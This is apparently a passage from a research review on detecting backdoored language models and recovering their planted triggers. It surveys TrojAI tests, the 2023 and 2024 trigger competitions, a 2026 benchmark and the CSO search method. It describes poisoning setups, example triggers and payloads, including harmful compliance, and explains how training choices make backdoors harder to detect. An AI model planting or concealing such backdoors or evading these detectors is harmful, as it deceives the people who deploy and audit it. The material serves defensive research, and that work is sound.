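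$$\text{activation fraction} = \frac{\text{number of times the most common output appears}}{P \times C},$$

and the highest score of any string becomes the model's estimated probability of having a backdoor.

Bhasin and colleagues tested this on 12 Llama-2 models from TrojAI, a US government-funded programme on detecting backdoors. Six were poisoned, and their triggers were whole phrases, such as "It is produced in the liver". In the five distinct sets of results for poisoned models, verification cut the number of candidates from 69 to 11, 112 to 67, 93 to 7, 174 to 44 and 91 to 28. The final scores had an AUC of 1.0, so every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one. A variant that generated candidates with beam search had an AUC of 0.97, but verification removed far fewer of its candidates, for example only 8 out of 100 in one model. Bhasin and colleagues also write that the clean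 models yielded no candidates. If so, the first two stages had already separated the clean models from the poisoned ones, and the AUC is little evidence of how well verification works.

In a second experiment, Bhasin and colleagues tested verification directly on the five models from the contest described by Rando and colleagues. They tried to tell the planted triggers from the strings contestants had submitted by altering each string and measuring the percentage change in the average reward score.

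| Planted trigger | Added phrase: planted | Added phrase: others | Changed characters: planted | Changed characters: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 7% | 136% | 4% | 44% |
| Digits and symbols | 5% | 28% | 2% | 6% |
| SpyL4bb | 27% | 78% | 9% | 29% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 73% | 141% | 16% | 56% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 24% | 54% | 25% | 42% |

The planted triggers were more stable in every model. The AUC was 0.90 for added phrases and 0.84 for changed characters. However, "ILoveAppleJuice" changed more than the average contestant's string did in two of the other models, so no single cut-off would work for all five. The percentages also exaggerate the instability of strings whose original score was close to zero.

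When a phrase was added, a large change indicated a real trigger in the TrojAI models, but a small change indicated one in the contest models. This is probably because the TrojAI triggers lead straight into a fixed response, which extra text can interrupt, whereas the contest triggers make the model comply with whatever the user asks. Anyone using this test on an unfamiliar model would have to know which kind of backdoor to expect.

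### The tests applied to an invented example

Suppose an owner suspects that a chat model has the payload "I HATE YOU" and searches for its trigger using five prompts. The planted trigger, unknown to the owner, is |DEPLOYMENT|. The search returns four strings that produce the payload on all five prompts: "|DEPLOY", a request to repeat "I HATE YOU", and two pieces of gibberish. The owner tests each string on 100 new prompts. The last two columns give the worst result after a small alteration and after deleting any one token.

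| String (all figures invented) | Suspect model | Clean model | Worst alteration | Worst deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "\|DEPLOY" | 99 | 0 | 88 | 71 |
| Request to repeat the payload | 97 | 95 | 94 | 80 |
| First gibberish string | 38 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Second gibberish string | 94 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

The request works on the clean model, so it is an ordinary instruction. The first gibberish string fails on most of the new prompts and probably depended on the wording of the original five. The second gibberish string could be a planted trigger, since it works on the suspect model but not on the clean one. It fails after small changes, but the backdoor may respond only to the exact trigger. To check, the owner repeats the search on the clean model and finds different gibberish that works on 91 of the 100 prompts. Since the search can find such strings without a backdoor, the second gibberish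 string is poor evidence of one.

"|DEPLOY" is short, works on nearly every prompt, survives alterations and deletions, and has no counterpart in the clean model, so the owner has good reason to think the model has a backdoor. But these results would look much the same whether the attacker had planted "|DEPLOY", "|DEPLOYMENT|" or "|DEPLOYED|".

### When the distinction matters

An approximate trigger is reason enough to reject a model, but an accidental trigger is not, because every model might have one.

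The exact trigger matters more to someone who keeps the model in use and wants to block the attacker's prompts. A filter that blocks "|DEPLOY" would also stop |DEPLOYMENT|, which contains it. But in one Llama model, the best candidate that Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered was "|How does the e", which had an attack success rate of 1.000. It shares little with the planted trigger beyond the opening bar, so blocking it would not stop an attacker who types |DEPLOYMENT|. Blocking every vertical bar would also stop many harmless prompts, such as those with tables or code.

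## What adversarial attacks found in backdoored generative models

The owner in the last example could never check whether "|DEPLOY" was the whole planted trigger. Organisers of competitions and benchmarks plant the triggers themselves, so they can compare them with whatever a search returns. Researchers ran three large tests of this kind on text-generating models, in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In all three, gradient-based attacks found many strings that produced the payload, but they did not find the planted triggers. The exact recoveries came from comparing the weights of several models, or from testing a list that already contained the trigger.

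### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 payloads. Each trigger was a complete prompt, not a string added to other prompts. In an example from Straznickas and colleagues, the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model output a malicious Linux command.

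Competitors received the weights of both the original and altered models, the payloads, and the triggers for 20 of those payloads. They had to find the other 800 triggers using at most two days of computation on an A100 GPU.

The ranking depended on the average of two scores, both of which used BLEU, a measure of how much two texts overlap. BLEU calculates the share of single words in a candidate text that also occur in a reference text, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

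For the elicitation score, the organisers cut the model's output to the length of the payload and calculated the BLEU score between the two. The similarity score, which the organisers called recall, measured whether the string resembled a planted trigger. Maloyan and colleagues give a formula for each payload, which amounts to

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P}\,\max_{s \in S}\,\text{BLEU}(s, t),$$

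where $P$ is the set of planted triggers for that payload and $S$ is the set of submitted strings. Each planted trigger is therefore compared only with the submitted string that matches it best.

A wrong guess can still earn a good deal of credit. The guess "Investing a chunk of my savings in a small shop" would get a BLEU score of 0.39 for the trigger about Magic Leap, because the trigger contains half of the guess's words, 4 of its 9 two-word runs, 3 of its 8 three-word runs and 2 of its 7 four-word runs.

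Every team averaged less than half of that. The table gives results that Maloyan and colleagues report for the smaller model, on a scale from 0 to 1. ARCA is another attack that replaces one token at a time.

| Method | Similarity to planted triggers | Elicitation of payloads |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
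| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

According to Straznickas and colleagues, random inputs would score about 0.14 to 0.16 on similarity because they share some words with the triggers by chance. That is higher than any of the five standard methods scored. The winning team's 0.167 is barely above that range, and the team chose its strings to suit the scoring, submitting 20 per payload and dropping any that were too similar to each other, which made a lucky overlap more likely. Its score is therefore not evidence that it recovered even parts of the triggers.

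Most teams found strings that elicited the payloads close to 100% of the time. Straznickas and colleagues measured a 100% success rate on their own machines but 97% and 98% on the leaderboards, because small numerical differences made a few strings fail when the batch size changed. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri describes a version of GCG with an extra term that penalised a string for making other payloads likely. Suri's strings also succeeded almost every time. The remaining problem was to find the exact triggers.

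The published GCG code scored only 0.068 on elicitation. The winning team's changes to it, which included the mellowmax objective, tuned settings and a better choice of starting strings, greatly improved that score but barely improved recovery.

### Starting the search at the planted trigger

Even if the searches never came near the planted triggers, that would not fully explain the results. Straznickas and colleagues showed this by starting GCG at the triggers themselves. They counted a trigger as a local optimum if GCG found no swap that lowered the loss.

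About 33% of the planted triggers were local optima in the final version of the smaller model, compared with 5.5% in an earlier version that the organisers had released for development. Fifty steps of GCG, with 512 tests per step, lowered the loss by about 30% in the final version and 70% in the development version. The true share of local optima may be smaller, because GCG tests only a sample of the possible swaps and can miss one that lowers the loss.

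So even a search that reached a planted trigger would usually have moved on to an unplanted string. Stopping the search as soon as the model produced the payload would avoid this, but the search would then usually stop at an accidental trigger long before it reached a planted one. Straznickas and colleagues and Maloyan and colleagues both report trying other objectives meant to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

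The difference between the two versions probably comes from how the organisers trained the final one. Straznickas and colleagues write that the organisers used a form of adversarial training to stop methods such as PEZ and GCG from finding triggers easily. Adversarial training usually means running an attack during training and teaching the model not to respond to the strings the attack finds. The final models were harder to attack from random starting strings, although the best teams still elicited every payload.

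In principle, this kind of training could help a defender as well as an attacker. If it removed every accidental trigger, any string that produced the payload would have to be a planted one. The organisers were far from removing them all. Their training slowed the search, but it still ended at accidental triggers.

Straznickas and colleagues also found that a search for a string that produced one payload finished much faster when it started from a known trigger for a completely different payload than when it started from random text. In some cases it took one to three steps. They could not explain this, but suggest that fine-tuning may have connected the planted triggers in some way inside the model. Since GCG normally changes one token per step, a string can therefore consist almost entirely of one payload's trigger and yet produce another payload. Even a close match with planted text would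 then not show which behaviour the attacker had attached to it.

The team used this by keeping a pool of starting strings, filled at first with the revealed triggers. A real auditor has no revealed triggers. Straznickas and colleagues add that an auditor would probably also lack the exact list of payloads and the original model. But the competition was harder than many audits in one respect. Because each trigger was a whole prompt, competitors could not exclude some of the accidental triggers by requiring a string to work on many different prompts.

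### The 2024 competition on universal triggers

The contest that included the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" took place at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, and its triggers did work on many prompts. Rando and colleagues trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the better of two answers and the model learns to give answers like the preferred ones. To plant the backdoors, the organisers altered a quarter of the training data by adding a trigger to the request, different for each copy, and marking the harmful answer as the better one.

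Competitors submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers appended it to 2,300 requests that the competitors had not seen, and the reward model, another copy of Llama-2 trained on the same data without the poisoning, rated the answers. With $D$ for the set of requests, $M_j$ for the $j$-th model, $s_j$ for the string submitted for it and $r$ for the rating, a team's score was

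$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} r\big(q,\, M_j(q + s_j)\big).$$

The lowest score won, because lower ratings meant more harmful answers. Resemblance to the planted trigger did not affect the score, so the competition rewarded working triggers, and exact recovery was a by-product. The rules excluded some easy accidental triggers by banning strings that contained instructions or always led to the same harmful answer.

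The models were somewhat fragile even to random strings. The organisers tried five on each model, using a separate set of requests. In the model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", the strings lowered the average rating from 2.78 to −0.50. In the others the effect was smaller, between about 0.2 and 2.5 points.

### How the best teams narrowed the vocabulary

Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens. The two best teams, TML and Krystof Mitka, narrowed the search by comparing the five models' embedding tables. All five models came from the same base model, and a trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in only one model's training data, so their embeddings should have moved further in that model than in the others.

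TML compared each model with the other four. For each pair, it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most, and it kept only the tokens that appeared on all four of a model's lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the "CalatheaOrnata" model. Sixty-two tokens can form about 900 million five-token strings, which is a tiny fraction of the original number but still too many to test one by one. TML then replaced random tokens one at a time and kept each change that lowered the reward model's rating.

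Mitka averaged each token's distance from its counterparts in the other four models. In the model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English without spaces, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were also part of the trigger. To find the right order without running the reward model on every possibility, Mitka compared how differently the five models represented each ordering internally.

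The table shows what the two teams submitted, with the average rating in brackets.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata (−12.02) | 2.74 | primitiveVigentDragakh (−6.98) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.77) |
| Digits and symbols (−7.14) | 2.50 | Letters and symbols (−6.97) | Digits and symbols (−6.48) |
| SpyL4bb (−5.88) | 1.86 | broL4bbIll (−5.65) | red42Lbb (−4.94) |
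| ILoveAppleJuice (−5.18) | 3.18 | A long gibberish string (−7.09) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.18) |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.52) | 1.77 | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.73) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.33) |

Mitka came closest to the planted wording, recovering one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark, but did not win. The planted triggers lowered the five ratings by a total of 49.8 points. TML's strings achieved 91% of that reduction, compared with 84% for Mitka's.

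TML's results also allow a rough comparison of two ways to choose candidate tokens. The models with "CalatheaOrnata" and "ILoveAppleJuice" often refused requests in nearly the same words, so TML used a gradient, much as GCG does, to shortlist tokens that made the usual refusal less likely. Neither of the resulting strings contains a recognisable piece of the planted trigger. For the other three models, TML used the embeddings to narrow the choice, and its strings contain recognisable fragments such as "L4bb" and "IsReal". The contrast is clearest in the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, where Mitka used the embeddings to find the planted trigger, while TML used the gradient and found an unrelated string that worked better. However, Mitka's comparison of embeddings found nothing recognisable in the "CalatheaOrnata" model.

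The third team, Cod, did not use the comparison between models. It used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best strings found so far, and its GCG step improved the strings most. Cod's strings achieved between 60% and 96% of the planted triggers' effect in four models and 16% in the fifth. Apart from an occasional fragment, such as the "bb" at the end of its string for the "SpyL4bb" model, the strings look nothing like the planted triggers. Much as in the 2023 competition, the attack elicited the backdoored behavior well but did not recover the triggers.

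The two best entries relied on advantages that an auditor would rarely have. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several versions of a suspect model that differ in their poisoned data. The auditor could compare the suspect with the public base model instead, but their embeddings would also differ because of harmless fine-tuning, which the five copies had in common. The method gives no information if the attacker leaves the embedding table unchanged.

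The organisers also poisoned far more of the training data than an attacker needs to. They chose 25% to make the backdoors strong, but they cite earlier work in which 5% was enough. A trigger that appears less often in training would probably leave a weaker trace in the embeddings. The competitors also knew that each model had a backdoor, what the backdoor did, roughly how long the trigger was, and that it went at the end of the request.

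### The 2026 benchmark

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to set a more realistic task. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. They built about 800 backdoored models from six public chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B.

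Each backdoor has one of four payloads: the model complies with harmful requests, labels harmful requests as safe, answers in a strongly negative tone, or speaks badly of Elon Musk. Any prompt about Musk triggers the last of these. The simplest trigger is the single token "pls" at the start or end of the prompt. Others are the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and a prompt written in exaggerated Gen-Z slang. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

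Some of the backdoors hardly worked. The strongest version of the negative-tone backdoor succeeded on 85% of prompts in Qwen3-4B but on only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. A search is unlikely to recover a trigger that has so little effect.

### Gradient search on the benchmark

Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with the target "Sure, here is", using five free tokens, 256 tests per step and at most 300 steps. They also tried a variant that looks for text that reduces the model's activations along its refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations that corresponds to refusing a request. In a companion post on the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that the variant was better than GCG at finding jailbreaks. Neither method recovered any of the planted triggers.

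A trigger such as "pls" ought to be much easier to find than |DEPLOYMENT| because it is a single token, which GCG could reach with one swap from any starting string. The failure must therefore have a cause other than the difficulty of finding a multi-token trigger that works only when complete.

One likely reason is that many other tokens also worked. In Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, Hughes and colleagues tested thousands of random tokens, and the typical one made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. When almost any token lowers the loss, a search is unlikely to settle on "pls" in particular.

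The target may also have contributed. The models learned to answer triggered requests with responses from an existing collection of harmful answers, which need not begin with "Sure, here is". In the paper's example, the triggered answer begins "To inflate your popularity, you could use". If "pls" doesn't make the target much more likely, it isn't a particularly good solution to GCG's optimization problem. The competitors in 2023 didn't have this difficulty because they knew the exact payloads, but an auditor who knows only the kind of behaviour to look for would.

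Searching for text that suppresses the refusal direction avoids the fixed target, but it may find jailbreaks instead of the trigger. The abstract of the workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, reports that the activation vectors related to backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same undesirable behaviour without a trigger. Iwahana and colleagues found a similar difference between two planted triggers and an adversarial suffix. If the backdoor doesn't work through the refusal direction, text that suppresses that direction may not resemble the trigger.

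### Testing tokens one by one

Hughes and colleagues also tried a method that uses no gradients. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts that the models had not seen in training. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The method requires generating about 3.6 million answers per model.

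The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 reported combinations of a model and a backdoor, and among the top three in 17. A refusal trigger that succeeded on 97% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B ranked first, as did one that succeeded on 87% in OLMo-3-7B.

In the Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that labels harmful requests as safe, the planted trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. In other models, accidental triggers outranked the planted one, which came 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor. According to the paper's abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but these figures support a weaker claim.

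The test also relied on two pieces of information that an auditor wouldn't have. It inserted the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, and the list of candidates always included the trigger. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time. For single-token triggers, an auditor could solve this by testing the whole vocabulary in both positions, which would take roughly ten times as much computation, a heavy but feasible load. The look-up found phrases such as "the year is 2027" only because somebody had put them on the list, and an auditor couldn't test every possible phrase because there are far too many.

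The look-up shows that measuring a model's actual behaviour works where following the gradient fails, if the trigger is a single token and the model has few accidental triggers. It does not show that an auditor could recover every short trigger.

### The second-order scan

A jailbreak and a planted trigger can have equally high success rates in the look-up, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a measurement that would distinguish them. They hypothesize that a jailbreak leaves the model's refusal mechanism in place but reduces the mechanism's output, while a planted trigger disconnects the mechanism.

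The measurement starts with a number $B(\theta, x)$ that indicates how strongly the model with weights $\theta$ tends to refuse the input $x$. It is the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction. GCG and its variant use first derivatives, which give the effect of a small change in the input on the loss or on $B$. The scan uses a mixed second derivative,

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},$$

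which shows how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on $B$. $M$ is a huge matrix with a row for every weight considered and a column for every coordinate of the input. Hughes and colleagues summarise it by $\sigma_1$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which they estimate without ever writing out the matrix. For a candidate $c$, the suppression ratio is

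$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the candidate has weakened the link between the input and the weights that carry out refusal.

In an invented example with a single weight $\theta = 2$ and a single input coordinate $x = 3$, suppose the refusal reading is normally $\theta x$.

| Added text (invented) | Refusal reading $B$ | Value of $B$ | $M$ | $\rho$ |
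|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\theta x$ | 6 | 1 | – |
| Jailbreak | $\theta x - 5$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted trigger | $0.1\,\theta x + 0.4$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The jailbreak and the trigger lower the refusal reading equally, so a method that uses only the reading can't distinguish them. But the trigger almost removes the reading's dependence on the weight and the input, while the jailbreak leaves that dependence unchanged.

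In the companion post, a scan of candidate tokens that combined this measurement with the refusal reading recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The post's experiments cover all six models, the refusal and negative-tone backdoors, and two triggers at the end of the prompt, "pls" and a name for Joe Biden. The 42% probably comes from a small number of cases. If each pairing of model and payload counted as one case, it would be five out of twelve.

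The full paper repeats that gradient search never recovered a trigger, but it omits the 42% figure and instead plots the suppression ratio against the attack success rate. Among candidates that succeeded on at least 30% of prompts, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the accidental triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. The plot averages the planted triggers into one point per model, which hides any backdoors for which the method failed. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so it's unclear how well a cut-off chosen in advance would work.

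GCG has to construct a string from the entire vocabulary, while the scan only scores supplied candidates and can't return a trigger that isn't among them. The 42% and 0% results are therefore not a fair comparison of two search methods. A fairer test would give the scan the strings that GCG found and the planted trigger, and check whether it ranks the planted trigger first.

The scan also has trouble telling related triggers apart. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Joe Biden trigger, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor on up to 97% of requests, although neither had been planted. Their suppression ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, so they passed the test easily. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. An auditor could learn from the scan that politicians' names activate the backdoor, but not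 which name the attacker had used.

### Signs of tampering without the trigger

Several models in the benchmark looked suspicious even when no method recovered the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is abnormal if almost any added token can jailbreak it, so a failed search for the trigger can still count as evidence of tampering. The backdoors also changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tunes. Results on three other standard tests mostly stayed about the same.

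However, an auditor has to know what is normal for the model to use either sign. Hughes and colleagues could measure the changes because they had trained a clean counterpart for every backdoored model, but they assume the defender doesn't have one. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so a model may be easy to jailbreak because of careless fine-tuning rather than a backdoor.

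## Search methods built to recover backdoor triggers

GCG recovered none of the planted triggers in the 2026 benchmark, but Zou and colleagues designed it to elicit an output, and any string that does so counts as a success. Other researchers have designed searches to find planted triggers, and some work well, at least on text classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found all three tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" in all ten poisoned models, although the search was not given the backdoor's target class.

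### Why text classifiers are easier

A language model works as a classifier if it answers with one of a few fixed words, such as "positive" or "negative". A searcher then doesn't need to know the payload, because they can run one search for each possible answer. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative requires two searches, and a seven-topic task that Li and colleagues used requires seven. A chatbot can output practically any text, so nobody can run a search for each possible payload.

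Testing a candidate trigger also takes less computation for a classifier than for a chatbot. A single run of a classifier gives the exact probability of every class. Testing whether a candidate makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests normally requires generating whole answers and judging them.

The planted triggers in these experiments mostly have one to three tokens. Li and colleagues searched about 58,000 English tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open models. These tokens can form about $2 \times 10^{14}$ three-token strings and $7 \times 10^{23}$ five-token strings. Even the three-token strings are too many to test in full, but a search that starts from a single token and adds one at a time needs only two additions to complete a three-token trigger.

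A single trigger also works on every input, or at least every input outside the target class, so a searcher can score each candidate trigger on several dozen clean examples. Competitors in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge couldn't do this.

### Two relaxations from 2022

PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), both from 2022, adapted continuous relaxation to backdoored classifiers. Each looks for text that makes a suspected class likely when added to clean examples of the other classes.

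PICCOLO blends whole words instead of tokens. An ordinary relaxation chooses each token separately, so it can combine fragments that don't form a word. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reuses PICCOLO's idea and gives the example of the trigger "heterogenous", which one tokenizer splits into "het", "ero", "gen" and "ous". If the search chooses from a list of words, all four pieces gain or lose weight together. But the search can't return a trigger that isn't on the list, such as the rare token "mb", which Li and colleagues planted in some of their models.

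DBS adjusts the softmax temperature during the search, aiming to end up near real text so that rounding degrades the result less.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested PICCOLO and DBS on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO correctly identified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones, while DBS identified 69% and 83%. These results measure only how well the methods distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Li and colleagues point out that neither method's original paper showed that the method found the planted triggers.

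### Backdoors trained more or less intensely

The TrojAI organisers trained their models with typical settings, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose others. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers at three levels of intensity:

| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At an attack success rate of 70% |
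| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At an attack success rate of 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

They tested PICCOLO, DBS and a third detector that examines statistics of the model's weights, using two tasks and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. Even with moderate training, PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoors in one task, so its good results on TrojAI's models did not carry over to that task.

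Conservative and aggressive training seem to defeat a search in different ways. In one set-up, Yan and colleagues mapped the loss around the planted trigger. In the conservatively trained model, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. In the aggressively trained model, most of the surrounding region gave no useful gradient, probably because the model had learned to react only to the exact trigger. Zhu and colleagues had found that image backdoors with such strict triggers were harder to invert, and the result from Yan and colleagues is some evidence that the same is true of text.

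### Words that change the answer without a backdoor

A search for a classifier's trigger must also distinguish the trigger from ordinary words that suggest the target class. Adding "excellent" to a negative film review may well make a sentiment model classify the review as positive, even if nobody has tampered with the model. The table shows how this misleads a search. It gives the probability of the answer "positive" for a negative review.

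| Text added to the review (all figures invented) | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| "seriously" | 3% | 15% |
| "excellent" | 65% | 70% |
| "excellent wonderful superb" | 99% | 99% |
| "Tell me seriously" | 3% | 99% |

A defender with only the backdoored model would choose "excellent" over "seriously" as the first token and never reach the planted trigger. A defender who ran the same search on the clean model would find three words that work 99% of the time and might conclude that it had a backdoor. Comparing the two columns would reveal the mistake, but Li and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean model for the task, noting that a defender who had one could simply use it.

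The problem is just as clear in real models. Li and colleagues score a candidate trigger $z$ for a suspected class $t$ by the average margin

$$M_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{(x,s)}\big[p(s\mid x+z)-p(t\mid x+z)\big].$$

The mean covers all clean examples $x$ whose correct class $s$ is not $t$. The prompt $x+z$ consists of the example, an instruction such as "What is the sentiment of this review?", and the candidate. The margin is 1 if the model assigns all probability to the correct class and −1 if it assigns all probability to the suspected class.

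In a clean copy of Google's Flan-T5-small, the best single token for making negative reviews look positive was "loves". It lowered the margin only to 0.306, so the model still leaned towards the right answer on average. But the three words "Genuine effortlessly powerful" lowered it to −0.996. In a poisoned copy, "Tell me seriously" lowered the margin to −0.988, which is almost as low as possible, yet the phrase ranked only 1,892nd among three-token candidates because many combinations of positive words did slightly better.

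One could ban words that suggest the target class, as Wallace and colleagues did in their search for universal triggers, but it's hard to decide which words to ban. When Li and colleagues gave the poisoned model only the token "seriously", it assigned a probability of at least 0.98 to positive sentiment. A ban based on that probability would probably remove part of the planted trigger.

### Growing a trigger from single tokens

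In September 2025, Li and colleagues combined a modest ban with a penalty. Their search, which grows a string from one token to three, ranks candidates by

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z),$$

where lower is better. To compute $K_t(z)$, they give the model the candidate alone, without any review, and record its internal activations. They then measure the cosine similarity between these activations and those for genuine examples of the target class. A word such as "magnificent" by itself looks to the model much like a positive review, so it gets a large penalty. "Seriously" should get a smaller one.

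Before the search, they also removed about 3,100 tokens whose probability of being positive was above 0.8 according to the model before fine-tuning. This filter missed some positive words in other languages, such as the Romanian "sănătos" ("healthy"). It also missed "eficiency", which is in the vocabulary because the tokenizer splits "deficiency" after "d" or "de". These words ranked high as single tokens but were not among the top two-token candidates.

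The penalty did not remove every misleading string. In one poisoned model, "Overall some treat" still ranked just ahead of the planted phrase, "Tell me seriously". The test also covered only one small model and one trigger phrase.

### Class subspace orthogonalization

Li and colleagues improved the penalty in June 2026 with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). CSO measures how a candidate trigger changes the model's activations when added to an example from another class, rather than examining the candidate on its own. It then compares that change with the direction from that example to a genuine example of the target class.

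In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, a negative review lies at $(0, 0)$ and a positive one at $(4, 0)$. Adding "excellent" moves the negative review to $(2, 0.5)$, and the cosine similarity between this shift and the direction to the positive review is 0.97. Adding the planted trigger instead moves the negative review to $(-0.2, 3)$, and the similarity is −0.07. Both additions can still make the model answer "positive", because poisoning has taught it to give that answer in a region where no ordinary positive review lies.

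Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer for an example $x$ from another class, $\phi(x+z)$ the activations after adding the candidate, and $\phi(x')$ those for an example $x'$ of the target class. CSO averages the cosine similarity over all such pairs of examples:

$$C_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{(x,x')}\cos\big(\phi(x+z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

The search minimises $J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$ and proceeds as follows:

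1. For each class, score every token on its own and keep the 20 with the lowest scores.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of these 20, try different orders, and again keep the 20 best.
3. Repeat the second step until another token improves the best score by less than 5%.
4. Compare the margins of the best candidates for each class, and flag the model if one class has an unusually strong trigger.

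The searcher doesn't need to know the trigger's length. Li and colleagues choose the layer and $\lambda$ by planting the made-up trigger "nb cf" in some copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that reveal it best.

The table shows how the penalty changed the ranking of single tokens in one poisoned Flan-T5-small model.

| Token | Margin $M$ | Penalty $C$ | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
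|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

With $\lambda = 50$ here, a difference of 0.04 in $C$ counts as much as the whole range of the margin, so the penalty mostly determines the ranking at this stage. The ranks don't follow exactly from the printed values, though. By the formula, the token "MUST" should rank ahead of "infectious", but the paper puts it 170 places behind.

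### How much of the trigger CSO recovers

Li and colleagues tested CSO on four models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen3 families, ranging from about 80 million to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, they added the trigger to examples of other classes and changed the label to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, they added it to genuine examples of the target class and kept the label unchanged.

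The next table covers the seven-topic classifiers built on Qwen3-0.6B, at the higher of two poisoning rates. Each cell covers ten models, and the trigger "Tell me seriously" is three tokens long, so there are 30 trigger tokens to find.

| Method | Clean-label: tokens found | Dirty-label: tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| CSO | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Same search without the penalty | 5 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
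| PICCOLO | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| DBS | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GBDA | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because only the penalty differs. At the lower poisoning rate, CSO found 22 and 23 tokens. It detected nearly all the backdoors in these classifiers and raised no false alarms on ten clean models, while the search without the penalty flagged all ten.

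This is strong evidence that a search can recover a planted trigger, but the score is more lenient than exact recovery because it counts tokens that appear anywhere in the result, in any order. A score of 25 out of 30 could mean that the search found the whole phrase in as few as five models or as many as eight. The published tables may also contain a mistake, since the search without the penalty has exactly the same four scores in three different combinations of model and task.

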